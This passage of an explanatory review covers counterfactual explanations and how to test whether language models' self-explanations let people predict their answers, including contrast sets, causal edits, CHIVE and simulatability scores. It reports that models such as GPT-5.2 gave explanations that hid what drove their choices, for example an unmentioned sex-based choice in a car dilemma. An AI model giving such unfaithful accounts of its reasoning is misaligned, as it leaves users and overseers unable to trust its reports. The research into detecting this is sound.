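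This method also assumes that the training data can show how changes in different features compare. Suppose a second bank uses the same loan formula but serves people with similar salaries, so the typical spread of income is 5 instead of 15. The income change now has size 7.5 / 5 = 1.5, while the debt change still has size 1.0. The first bank would tell the applicant to earn more and the second would tell her to pay off debt, although she and the formula are the same in both cases. She cares about how much money, time and effort each change would take, which differs from person to person and isn't in either bank's data.

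Explanations also tend to leave out the rest of a person's life. Someone who needs the health insurance that comes with a new job is unlikely to stay in their current one to improve a credit score. Explanations also include only a few features, so an applicant following the advice about income may change jobs without knowing that length of employment counts.

The last assumption is that the model is stable, monotonic and limited to two outcomes. Retraining can change the model and make an explanation false. In a monotonic model, moving further in the recommended direction never hurts an applicant's chances. But a model could learn to favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, and an applicant who waited too long would pass the favoured range. Lenders also decide interest rates as well as approvals, so a counterfactual that leads to an expensive loan may not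 help someone who would accept only a cheap one.

Barocas and colleagues add that these choices give the lender power. The lender could, for instance, recommend the changes that lead to its most profitable interest rate. Giving applicants many counterfactuals, or a tool for trying their own, would reduce that power but eventually reveal the model, which lenders want to keep secret.

Much of this criticism concerns advice to applicants, so it applies less when the bank is testing its own model. A developer can set an invented applicant's income to 47.5 without considering whether she could earn that much, and the bank can inspect as many counterfactuals as it likes without disclosing anything. The problem of scale remains, because a developer who looks only at the closest counterfactual may see that a change in income flips the decision but miss that a change in debt does too.

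Wachter and colleagues also defend changing features independently, because one purpose of an explanation is to help people spot mistakes in their data. If a credit file shows a debt of 15 and the true figure is 10, correcting it changes only the debt, so the simple counterfactual is right.

### Minimal actions instead of minimal changes

For people who want to know what to do, Karimi and colleagues propose searching for the action that takes the least effort instead of the closest changed input. This requires a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others and on background factors specific to the person. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) describes the method. An action sets one or more features to new values, the background factors stay the same, and the equations determine the remaining features. The search looks for the easiest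 action that flips the decision.

Suppose that people in the loan example use a fifth of any extra income to pay off debt:

debt = u − 0.2 × income

Here u stands for everything else that affects a person's debt. The applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 15, so her u is 15 + 8 = 23. If her income rises to 45.8, the equation gives a debt of about 13.8, and the model's score reaches 1.0. She therefore needs a raise of 5.8, compared with 7.5 in the ordinary counterfactual. She would still have to cut her debt by 5 if she reduced it directly, because debt has no effect on income in this causal model.

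The result depends on the equation being correct. Suppose the better job requires a car, and her debt rises by a fifth of the extra income. A raise to 45.8 then gives her a score of about 0.86, and the 47.5 from the ordinary counterfactual gives about 0.91. She would need an income of about 50.7 to flip the decision. Because the causal model has the wrong sign for the effect of income on debt, its recommendation falls further short than the ordinary counterfactual, which uses no causal model.

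Wachter and colleagues left out causal models partly because accurate ones are so hard to build. Dandl and colleagues agree that the causal structure is rarely known, but they conclude that counterfactuals without a causal model are generally unsuitable as recommendations. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) offers a compromise for cases where the model's equations are uncertain. One of its two approaches estimates an action's average effect on people similar to the applicant. The bank then needs less causal knowledge about her in particular, but it can tell her only that a raise would probably be enough.

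## Building counterfactual test cases

Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications, and the model's explanation for a refusal is that the applicant's debt was too high and her town did not affect the decision. A tester could check the claim about the town by changing only the town and seeing whether the refusal stands. Finding the smallest change that flips the decision would not check that claim.

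A counterfactual test case consists of an edited application and the model's measured answer to it. Testers choose the edit to test a claim about how the model behaves, so the answer need not change, as it must in a counterfactual explanation. For example, suppose the claim is that the two-feature loan model would still have refused the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 if her debt had been slightly lower. With a debt of 12, she scores 1.6 − 0.72 = 0.88 and is refused, which supports the claim, whereas an approval would have refuted it.

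In a good test case, the tester knows exactly what changed. If changing the town in an application also makes the wording more polite, either change could explain a new answer. The input should be realistic, because a model's answer about an impossible person is weak evidence of how it treats real people. The change should be relevant to the claim being tested, and the result should be repeatable, since a language model may answer the same prompt differently on another run.

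A set of test cases also needs both edits that change the answer and edits that don't. If every edit flipped the answer, anyone could predict all the results without the explanation by always guessing "flip".

It is hard to make a single known change and keep the input realistic, because features tend to vary together. Each way of building test cases handles this conflict differently.

### Edits written by people

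For years, people wrote most of these edits by hand. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommended in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that the creators of language datasets make small changes to their own test examples, usually ones that change the correct answer. They call the edited versions of an example its contrast set. In one dataset, a model must decide whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. The original sentence describes two chow dogs face to face in one image. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes it false.

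"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" advises against looking at a model's answers while editing the test examples, since this would tailor the contrast set to that model's weaknesses. For many of the datasets, 1,000 examples took one person about a week. Models did up to 25% worse on the contrast sets than on the original tests.

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A wrong answer shows that the model's decision boundary is misplaced, but right answers cannot confirm that it is correct, because nobody can label every input near the original. Tests of explanations have the same limit. One failed case can refute a claim such as "the town played no part", but even a hundred passed cases cannot prove it, because other towns remain untested.

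Contrast sets test whether a model's answers are right, but checking an explanation requires knowing how those answers change, right or wrong. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) introduced a dataset for this purpose. Crowd workers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different. In the paper's simplified example, a four-star review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. The rating drops to two stars if the lobster is terrible and to three if the review doesn't mention it. The full dataset has 15,089 texts, and five workers checked each edit.

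The concept effect is the difference between a model's outputs on the original and edited versions of a review. It measures, for example, how much the food affects the model's rating of that review. Abraham and colleagues compared these measured effects with the predictions of several explanation methods. Most methods could not beat a simple baseline that replaces the edited review with a different real review containing the desired mix of praise and complaints.

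Besides cost, the main weakness of human edits is that the worker has to guess what the diner would have written. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIBERTy* that tests against such edits partly reward imitation of human editing. Like the crowd workers, a language model asked for a counterfactual review makes a few small changes to the text, so it can match their edits without identifying any causal effect.

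### Edits written by a language model

Language models make counterfactual edits much easier to produce, but the edits need checking. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses Anthropic's Claude Opus to change a person's gender in texts about lawyers and paralegals. The model has to change pronouns, titles, first names and names in email addresses, and must leave everything else alone. That includes awkward phrasing, because tidying the prose would introduce a second change. The model may also report that an edit isn't feasible. Claude Sonnet then judges each rewrite, and the researchers discard those that fail.

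Another precaution is to give the editor less text to rewrite. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026), the editor rewrites one to three sentences of a text, and the researchers copy the others back unchanged. They still have to discard edits that changed almost nothing, broke off early, or made no sense for the text, such as reversing cause and effect where it described neither. Their set also includes harmless paraphrases, which keep the same claims, names and numbers. A tester can use these as a control. If rewording alone often changes a model's answer, a changed answer after another kind of edit may be due to the new wording rather than the new content.

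Automatic edits can also change too little or too much. Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, give the example of turning praise for a laptop's trackpad into criticism. Changing "nice and smooth" to "poor and smooth" leaves half of the praise in place, while changing "easy to use" to "a bad laptop" criticises the whole machine instead of the trackpad. They propose keeping an edit only if it passes six checks: the targeted opinion flips, the other opinions stay the same, the overall meaning is similar, the edit is small, the sentence is fluent, and it doesn't contradict itself.

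A sentiment classifier decides whether the targeted opinion has flipped. The classifier has to be a person or a different model from the one under study. If the model under study were the classifier, only the cases in which it responded as expected would be kept, and its mistakes would disappear from the results.

### Real records that differ slightly

Mayne and colleagues create most of their data without editing. One of the three faults they find in earlier test sets is that most change one concept at a time, so they cannot test whether an explanation captures how features work together. For example, a lender's model might penalise debt only when income is low.

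Other test inputs are irrelevant or incoherent, especially those made by inserting random words or letting a language model edit freely. Changing one concept alone can also produce nonsense. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method of this kind to their own data, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later, and an executive earning less than $3,000 a month.

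The last fault is that a test input can be too far from the original, so that predicting the model's answer takes knowledge the explanation could not supply. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model's explanation compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to show that the hummingbird is heavier. The test question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The answer depends on the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation does not give.

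Mayne and colleagues build their own test set from tables of records, with the numbers already sorted into bands:

1. They remove duplicate rows.
2. For each record, they find all the others that differ from it in at most two features. They skip the record if it has fewer than ten such neighbours.
3. They pick neighbours at random, alternating between those with the same recorded outcome as the original and those with the other outcome, until the set reaches ten. They drop sets that are still too one-sided.

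They then sampled 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets. One pair consists of two married women in their thirties in entry-level sales jobs. The first has a bachelor's degree and up to two years at the company, and the second has a postgraduate degree and three to five years there. GPT-5.2 predicted that the first would leave soon and the second would stay, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that both would leave.

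Because the pair differs in two features, it also leaves the cause of the switch unclear. GPT-5.2 may have switched because of the degree, the time at the company or the combination, and a tester would need records that differ in only one of them to find out. Explanations also helped less with prediction as the limit on changed features rose in a test of one, three and five, so a limit of two is a compromise.

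The records are less natural than the method suggests, because only five of the seven datasets contain real ones. The employee dataset is synthetic, and a program generated the moral dilemmas in another. People with unusual combinations of features rarely have ten close neighbours, so the method skips those a model may be most likely to misjudge. It also balances the recorded outcomes, not the model's answers, so a model that predicts "no disease" for everyone would give the same answer to all ten patients in a perfectly balanced set.

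### Edits passed through a causal model

A tester can also change one concept and let a causal model update whatever depends on it, as in the search for minimal actions. Toker and colleagues do this for three kinds of text, including the personal statements that job applicants attach to their CVs. In their CV model, gender, race and age influence education, which in turn influences several other concepts:

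status = round(0.45 × education + 0.25 × age + noise)

experience = round(0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise)

volunteering = round(0.2 × education + 0.3 × status + noise)

certificates = round(0.15 × (education + experience) + noise)

Each concept has a small whole number as its value. Education runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate), and age is 1 for people between 33 and 44. The noise stands for everything else about the person.

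Consider a 41-year-old who left education after high school. She has low socioeconomic status (0), six to ten years of experience (1), no volunteering (0) and no certificates (0). Noise values of 0.1, 0.2, −0.35 and 0.1, in the order of the equations, are consistent with this. To give her a master's degree, the method goes through these steps:

1. It keeps her four noise values.
2. It sets education to 2. Her age, race and gender stay the same, because education does not affect them.
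3. It recomputes the rest. Status comes to 1.25, which rounds to 1, or medium. Experience comes to 1.3 and stays at 1. Volunteering comes to 0.35 and stays at 0. Certificates come to 0.55, which rounds to 1, so she now has some.
4. GPT-4o writes a new personal statement from the new values.

In the last step, GPT-4o receives the same template and persona as for the original statement, which keeps both texts on the same story. The template is an outline based on a real personal statement, and the persona supplies details such as a motive for choosing the career and a family anecdote. Toker and colleagues also set the temperature to 0, because random sampling often produced an entirely new narrative.

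The new statement is more coherent than one in which only the degree changes, but it differs from the original in three concepts. If a hiring model rates it higher, the certificates may have caused the increase. Comparing the two statements measures the total effect of education, including its effects through other concepts, so it cannot be used to check a claim that the model ignored certificates. To check that claim, a tester should change only the certificates, even if the resulting combination is unusual.

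The writing step can add further changes. In one published pair, the only listed difference is that the applicant's socioeconomic status rises from low to medium, but only the second statement says that she has led teams. Toker and colleagues treat GPT-4o as part of the causal model, so by their definition the added leadership experience is an effect of status. Someone testing a hiring model for class bias would call it a flaw in the test pair, because leadership is a legitimate reason to prefer a candidate.

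They also say that a temperature of 0 makes the measured effects exact. This is doubtful because the texts average 313 words, and long outputs can differ between runs even at that setting. Some differences between the two statements could therefore be due to chance.

Changed concepts may not appear in the text. Human annotators found 84.7% of the intended concept values in the personal statements, compared with 97.9% and 100% in the other two datasets. They rated the pairs 4.07 out of 5 for how plausibly the same person could have written both in a parallel world.

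### CHIVE's automated experiments

With all of these methods, the tester has to decide in advance which changes to try. A pipeline called CHIVE, published in August 2026, starts from a model's odd behaviour and looks for the cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built it to produce test cases for interpretability tools and to train models to predict their own behaviour. It has four steps:

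1. **Sampling.** The model under study answers 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each at a temperature of 1.
2. **Screening.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the 30 responses to each prompt and rates how unexpected the behaviour is from 1 to 5, using a rubric and five worked examples. A behaviour goes forward if it scores at least 3 and occurs in at least 30% of the responses. Claude also writes a yes/no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response, and this question stays fixed from then on.
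3. **Investigation.** A Claude agent tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, some to confirm a suspected cause and others to rule out rivals. After each edit, the model under study writes 30 new responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the fixed question for each response, and the share of "yes" answers is the new rate.
4. **Verification.** A judge model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation. It considers whether the question captures the behaviour, whether the descriptions of the edits match what changed, and whether the experiments isolate the cause. For test data, an investigation needs an average of at least 8 over five scores.

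The whole process costs about $1.90 per investigation, not counting the cost of running the model under study.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script. Its function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first value, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, treating "max" as the upper limit.

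When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code unchanged, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The error persisted with "upper" and "lower", which also suggest a range, but neutral names such as "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Gemma seems to have relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

### When a claim counts as true

Each investigation yields up to four claims, each predicting that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues label a claim true if the measured shift was 50 points or more and false if it was 15 or less. They discard claims with shifts in between, because rates based on 30 responses are imprecise.

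If p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after the edit, the standard error of the shift is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/30 + p₂(1 − p₂)/30)

This comes to 12.9 points for a behaviour that occurs half the time and an edit that does nothing. About a quarter of such edits would appear to shift the rate by more than 15 points, but only about 1 in 7,000 would appear to shift it by 50 or more.

The gap also makes it less likely that a real effect is labelled false. Suppose an edit really cuts a behaviour from 70% to 30% of responses, a shift of 40 points. If every measured shift below 30 points counted as false, chance would mislabel this edit about 16% of the time. With the limit at 15 points, that falls to about 2%.

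In the Gemma case, the rate fell from 86.7% to 3.3%, a shift of 83.3 points. The standard error is 7.0 points, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 70 to 97 points. That formula is unreliable for rates near zero. Newcombe's method handles them better and gives an interval of about 62 to 92 points. Both intervals are entirely above 50 points, so the claim counts as true.

The false claims are harder to spot than random edits would be because they come from causes the agent thought worth testing. The labels come from the measured rates, so they depend on Claude Sonnet reading the responses correctly but not on the agent's theory being right.

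Karvonen and colleagues then apply three filters. The first keeps claims whose explanation names a concrete mechanism, and they balance the remaining claims so that half are true and half false. In the second, an agent rebuilds each edit from its written description and runs it again. This is stricter than repeating the same prompt, because the effect has to hold when the edit is worded differently. It also guards against lucky results, which are more likely when an agent tries a dozen edits and reports the most informative one. The third filter removes edits that changed more than one thing.

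| Stage, for Gemma-3-27B | Claims left |
|---|---|
| All claims from 1,408 investigations | 4,433 |
| Concrete mechanism, equal numbers of true and false | 1,637 |
| Same result when an agent rebuilt the edit | 1,433 |
| Only one thing changed | 1,294 |

Fewer than a third of the claims are kept, and the selection favours behaviour with a clear cause. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to exclude cases such as a story whose heroine's name changes from Sarah to Anna after almost any edit. A bank should count such cases separately, because it would matter if its model's decisions were equally unstable.

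The method also does not work for rare behaviour. If an error appears in 30% of responses, its rate cannot fall by 50 percentage points, so even an edit that removes it completely does not produce a true claim. Even without an edit, an error that appears in 5% of responses would be absent from about one in five batches of 30 responses. Karvonen and colleagues say that studying less frequent behaviour would require more responses per edit.

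## Whether an explanation lets someone predict the model

Testers can use counterfactual test cases to score an explanation. Someone reads the explanation, guesses the model's answer to each edited input, and compares the guesses with the model's actual answers. If the explanation correctly describes what drives those answers, the guesses should be more accurate than guesses made without it. How well an explanation supports such guesses is called simulatability. Researchers use it as a practical stand-in for faithfulness because they can't check an explanation directly against a language model's true reasons, which nobody knows.

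### The two-step test

The predictor can be a person or another model. For each counterfactual input, the test goes like this:

1. The predictor sees the original input, the model's answer to it and the counterfactual input, and guesses the model's answer to the counterfactual input.
2. The predictor reads the explanation of the original answer and guesses again.
3. The tester runs the model on the counterfactual input and marks both guesses.

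Suppose the predictor knows that the loan model refused the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15, and has to guess what it would do if her income were 50. Without an explanation, the predictor would do little better than chance. Once the predictor reads that an income of 47.5 would have changed the decision, they can correctly guess approval (2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1). But the same explanation doesn't help them guess that cutting her debt to 8 would also get her the loan. An explanation's score therefore depends on which counterfactual inputs the tester picks.

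The first guess is a baseline, because predictors can often do well without an explanation. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal compared people's guesses with and without explanations in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), and later studies adopted their design.

Earlier tests of written explanations usually had someone predict the model's output for the same input that the explanation described. Chen and colleagues point out that such an explanation may give away the answer, as "she has too much debt to get the loan" does. Using a different input makes this less likely.

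### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues were the first to apply the counterfactual version of the test to free-text explanations. In their example, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" as well. If the model answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader, even though both answers are correct.

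They score explanations on two measures:

precision = correct expectations / inputs for which the explanation implies an answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those inputs

Suppose a tester asks the model whether sparrows, swans, penguins, ostriches and bats can fly, and it answers "no" only for penguins and ostriches. The question about bats doesn't count because the explanation covers only birds. The reader expected "yes" for all four birds but got it for two, so precision is 0.5. One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across the two. Ignoring "can", each pair of bird questions shares one word out of three, so similarity is 1/3 and generality is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

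Both measures are needed, because an explanation could be very precise but cover only a handful of nearly identical questions. In the experiments, explanations that covered more varied questions were neither more nor less precise.

Precision was 77% to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes/no questions that require combining several facts. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. It then answered that pork belly was not hard to find there.

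The 80% figure is hard to judge. A coin toss would get 50%, but Chen and colleagues did not ask anyone to guess without the explanation, so it is unknown how much the explanations contributed. They did check that an explanation's content matters. When they forced a model to justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

They also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were in their facts and logic. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.01 to 0.02), although different raters' scores correlated with each other at about 0.38. Each precision score was based on only about six questions, so noise could have hidden a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one. The result suggests that training language models on human approval, as developers often do, may not make explanations a better guide to what the models do.

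### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues include the guess without the explanation. If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the simplest measure of improvement is A₁ − A₀. This is unfair to explanations of predictable models: if A₀ is already 0.95, even a perfect explanation can add only 0.05. The most that any explanation can add is 1 − A₀, which is the predictor's original error rate. Dividing by it gives the normalized simulatability gain:

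NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. Out of 100 guesses, the predictor got 30 wrong before reading the explanations and 21 wrong afterwards, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 is also nine points, but it removes 90% of the errors, so the gain is 0.90. A gain of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means the predictor did better without them.

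The division also magnifies noise. If chance shifts A₁ by one percentage point, the normalized gain shifts by about 3 points when A₀ is 0.70, but by 20 points when A₀ is 0.95.

A gain of 1 may be impossible if the studied model answers the same input differently from run to run. To estimate the highest achievable gain, Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated the score of a hypothetical predictor that always guesses the model's most common answer. This ceiling was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, but the measured gains were about 35% for both. Randomness therefore explains some of the shortfall from 1. The rest could come from poor explanations or from predictors that misuse good ones, and the measure cannot distinguish between these causes.

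### Results for 18 language models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from 2025 on 7,000 pairs of records they built from tables of patients, employees and similar cases. Five language models, four of them among the 18, were the predictors. Explanations improved predictions for every tested model, with normalized gains from 11.0% for the smallest, Qwen3 0.6B, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalized gain of 34.7%.

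Larger models did not consistently explain themselves better. Within the Qwen 3 family, the gain rose with each increase in model size, reaching 35.6% for the 32B model. But the gain was 28.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, lower than the 33.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The explanations helped partly by correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes in the studied model's answers. When the answer stayed the same, predictors without an explanation wrongly guessed that it would change in 17% to 39% of cases. With an explanation, they did so in 12% to 20% of cases.

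The averages combine topics with very different gains. The gain was 42.8% for explanations of diabetes predictions and 6.0% for explanations of moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on moral dilemmas was −30.4%, so predictors would have done much better without the model's explanations.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. Across the ten models for which they list figures, the rate ranged from 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen3 0.6B. The label is somewhat too strong, because all five predictors might also have guessed wrong without the explanation. Some of these explanations may therefore have been useless rather than harmful.

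In one of their examples, the explanation does look misleading. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would avoid taking active measures because the numbers were equal. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved. The men died both times, so their sex seems to have determined the choice, but the explanation did not mention it. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

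The wider data offer little support for reading this as a sign that models hide socially sensitive reasons. In the income predictions, highly misleading explanations were about equally common whether or not the two records differed in race, sex or age. In the breast cancer data, the biggest increase was for a medical feature, radiation therapy. Misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when only one of the two patients had received it.

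### How the edit and the predictor affect the gain

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, by Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth of the University of Vienna, compares ways of editing the same yes/no questions. Language models wrote some of the new questions freely, and the others came from four controlled edits. The table shows how accurately GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers, without and then with GPT-4's chain of thought, and how accurately people predicted those answers using a mixture of chains of thought and explanations written after the answer.

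| Edit | Example | GPT-4.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New question by GPT-4 | A related question of any kind | 0.66 → 0.81 | 0.46 → 0.47 |
| Reversed assumption | "If there were no king of France but a president…" | 0.53 → 0.72 | 0.36 → 0.40 |
| Added context | "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger…" | 0.82 → 0.83 | 0.76 → 0.82 |
| Changed word | "a car" becomes "a sports car" | 0.35 → 0.50 | 0.76 → 0.80 |
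| Changed quantity | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 0.33 → 0.56 | 0.82 → 0.84 |

A tester who only added context would conclude that chains of thought barely help GPT-4.1 predict the model's answers, while one who only changed quantities would conclude that they help a lot. GPT-4.1 could already predict most of the answers when context was added, so its predictions had little room to improve.

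The figures for GPT-4.1 overstate how much it learned from the explanations, because it could decline to guess and the study counted each refusal as a wrong answer. On the questions written by GPT-4, GPT-4.1 guessed 77% of the time without the explanation and 92% with it, but the accuracy of its guesses barely changed, from 86% to 88%. If its refusals were replaced by coin flips, its overall accuracy would rise from about 78% to 85%, a gain of 7 points instead of 15.

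Weaker predictors gained more from explanations, which on average added about 30 points to GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy and 15 points to GPT-4.1's. Mayne and colleagues found the same pattern. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9% and that of the stronger Gemini 3 Flash from 79.4% to 84.2%.

The test may be unfair to explanations when the predictor is strong, because little room for improvement remains. Normalizing is meant to correct for this, but the normalized gains still differ, at 34% for Qwen3-32B and 23% for Gemini 3 Flash, based on the figures above. The comparison is rough because the stronger predictors made far fewer predictions, but it suggests that Gemini 3 Flash could already infer some of what the explanations contained.

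A normalized gain therefore depends on both the explanation and the predictor. It is more useful for ranking models, since the five predictors largely agreed on which models explained themselves best. Their agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

### When people make the predictions

The human results in the table come from 28 student volunteers who predicted GPT-4's answers. Unlike GPT-4.1, they always had to guess. Across all seven kinds of question, including two more sets written by language models, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. This is about 15 more correct answers out of 700, which could be due to chance.

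Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though some of the increase may come from seeing each question a second time. The rise is still a concern for anyone who plans to give explanations to staff or customers, because people who feel they understand a model may check it less.

The volunteers' written comments show how an explanation can mislead. They did well when the new question depended on a criterion stated in the explanation. But some guessed correctly at first, then changed their minds because of a convincing detail that did not affect the model's answer. One wrote that since the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would answer that police officers are in danger.

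Language models were poor substitutes for these volunteers. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the same yes/no guess as the volunteers about 60% of the time, when chance alone would produce 50% agreement. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but their instructions left less to judgment, since annotators had to decide which answer, if any, followed from the explanation. A high gain with a language model as predictor is therefore weak evidence that people would benefit, and even people who can predict a model well may not make better decisions with its help.

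### Different kinds of explanation

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares model-written explanations with feature attributions, which estimate how much each part of the input influenced the answer. Three small open models answered questions about encyclopedia passages. The attribution method altered parts of each passage, measured the effect on the model's answer, and used the results to rank sentences and words. A template then turned the ranking into text, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by a quotation.

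GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of predictions that matched the model's answer exactly.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| The sentence and its most influential word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
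| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word alone | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Missing information can't explain some of these differences. The explanation with both the sentence and the word helped less than the one with the sentence alone, even though it included the same sentence. GPT-5 mini seems to have been sensitive to the format. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced it as the predictor for Llama 3, the influential sentence added only 3.9 points, while the chain of thought still added 17.9.

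The advantage of chains of thought is surprising because Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between them and explanations written after the answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found no clear difference either, though explanations written afterwards did very slightly better.

This may be because the published prompts give the predictor the two questions and the model's first answer, but not the passage. An explanation that repeats facts from the passage can therefore help the predictor answer the second question itself, without revealing anything about how the model decides. In one example, GPT-5 mini had to predict how a model would answer when asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. It first guessed 1890. After reading in the chain of thought that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that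 the model would give no answer.

Mayne and colleagues got the opposite result for the Qwen 3 models, using predictors that saw both records in full. Short explanations written for the user helped more than the models' reasoning, which was over five times as long. Chains of thought may have an advantage only when they are short and the predictor lacks part of the input.

### General knowledge about the task

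Explanations may also help because they contain general knowledge about the task. An explanation that links chest pain during exercise to heart disease will help someone predict the answers of almost any competent model, including models that did not generate it.

The evidence suggests that this accounts for most of the gain. Hong and Roth gave the predictor one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict a different model. Llama 3's reasoning added 24.0 points for Llama 3 itself and an average of 18.2 points for the other two models, about three quarters as much. Mayne and colleagues reply to the objection with a similar test. A model's own explanations consistently helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalized gain.

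Someone who only wants to predict a model's answers may not care whether an explanation helps by describing that model or by describing the task in general. The difference matters much more to an auditor who suspects that a credit model treats certain towns differently than other models do, because a sensible account of lending in general would not reveal that.

### Free-text answers

People can't predict the exact wording of a summary or a piece of medical advice, so their predictions have to be scored another way. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, split each explanation into points and look for them in the model's output for another input. If a model explains that its news summaries include the key event, a quotation, the people involved and the consequences, and its summary of another article includes three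 of these, the precision is 3/4. The other article is used in the test only if it contains all four.

For news summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, precision was 0.81 to 0.89, depending on whether the explanation came before or after the summary. For medical suggestions, it was 0.51 to 0.59. But the main experiments did not include predictions made without an explanation, and almost any competent summary mentions the key event, so the news figures may be weak evidence about the explanations.

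The medical figures may make the explanations look worse than they are. A model might advise someone with chest pain during exercise to train less hard, then advise a second person with the same pain to stop taking a supplement high in caffeine. The different advice doesn't make its explanation to the first person wrong, because only the second person mentioned a supplement. The language model that split up the explanations also made mistakes in 43% of the medical ones, compared with 4% of those about news.

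### Tools that read a model's activations

Explanations can also come from tools that examine a model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues used their CHIVE test cases to evaluate three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at a chosen token. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features, each with a short label.

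The main predictor was Claude Opus 4.8. It read a conversation, a description of odd behaviour in that conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, such as renaming the parameters in the animation script that Gemma misdescribed. It estimated the probability that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. In one condition it had only this information, and in the others it could also use one of the tools up to five times.

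None of the tools improved predictions for either model studied, Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The researchers scored predictions by the chance that a true claim receives a higher probability than a false one, so random guessing scores 0.5. In every setting they tried on Gemma, access to a tool changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and no change was statistically distinguishable from zero.

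Karvonen and colleagues looked hard for a mistake in their setup. They replaced Claude with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, varied the number of tool calls from two to ten, and repeated the test on the full, unfiltered set of claims. They also had another Claude model try overnight to improve the prompts and settings. For short conversations, they gave the predictor the autoencoder's descriptions of every token at once. None of this improved the results.

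The tools' outputs sometimes led Claude to the right answer, but misled it about as often. They usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour.

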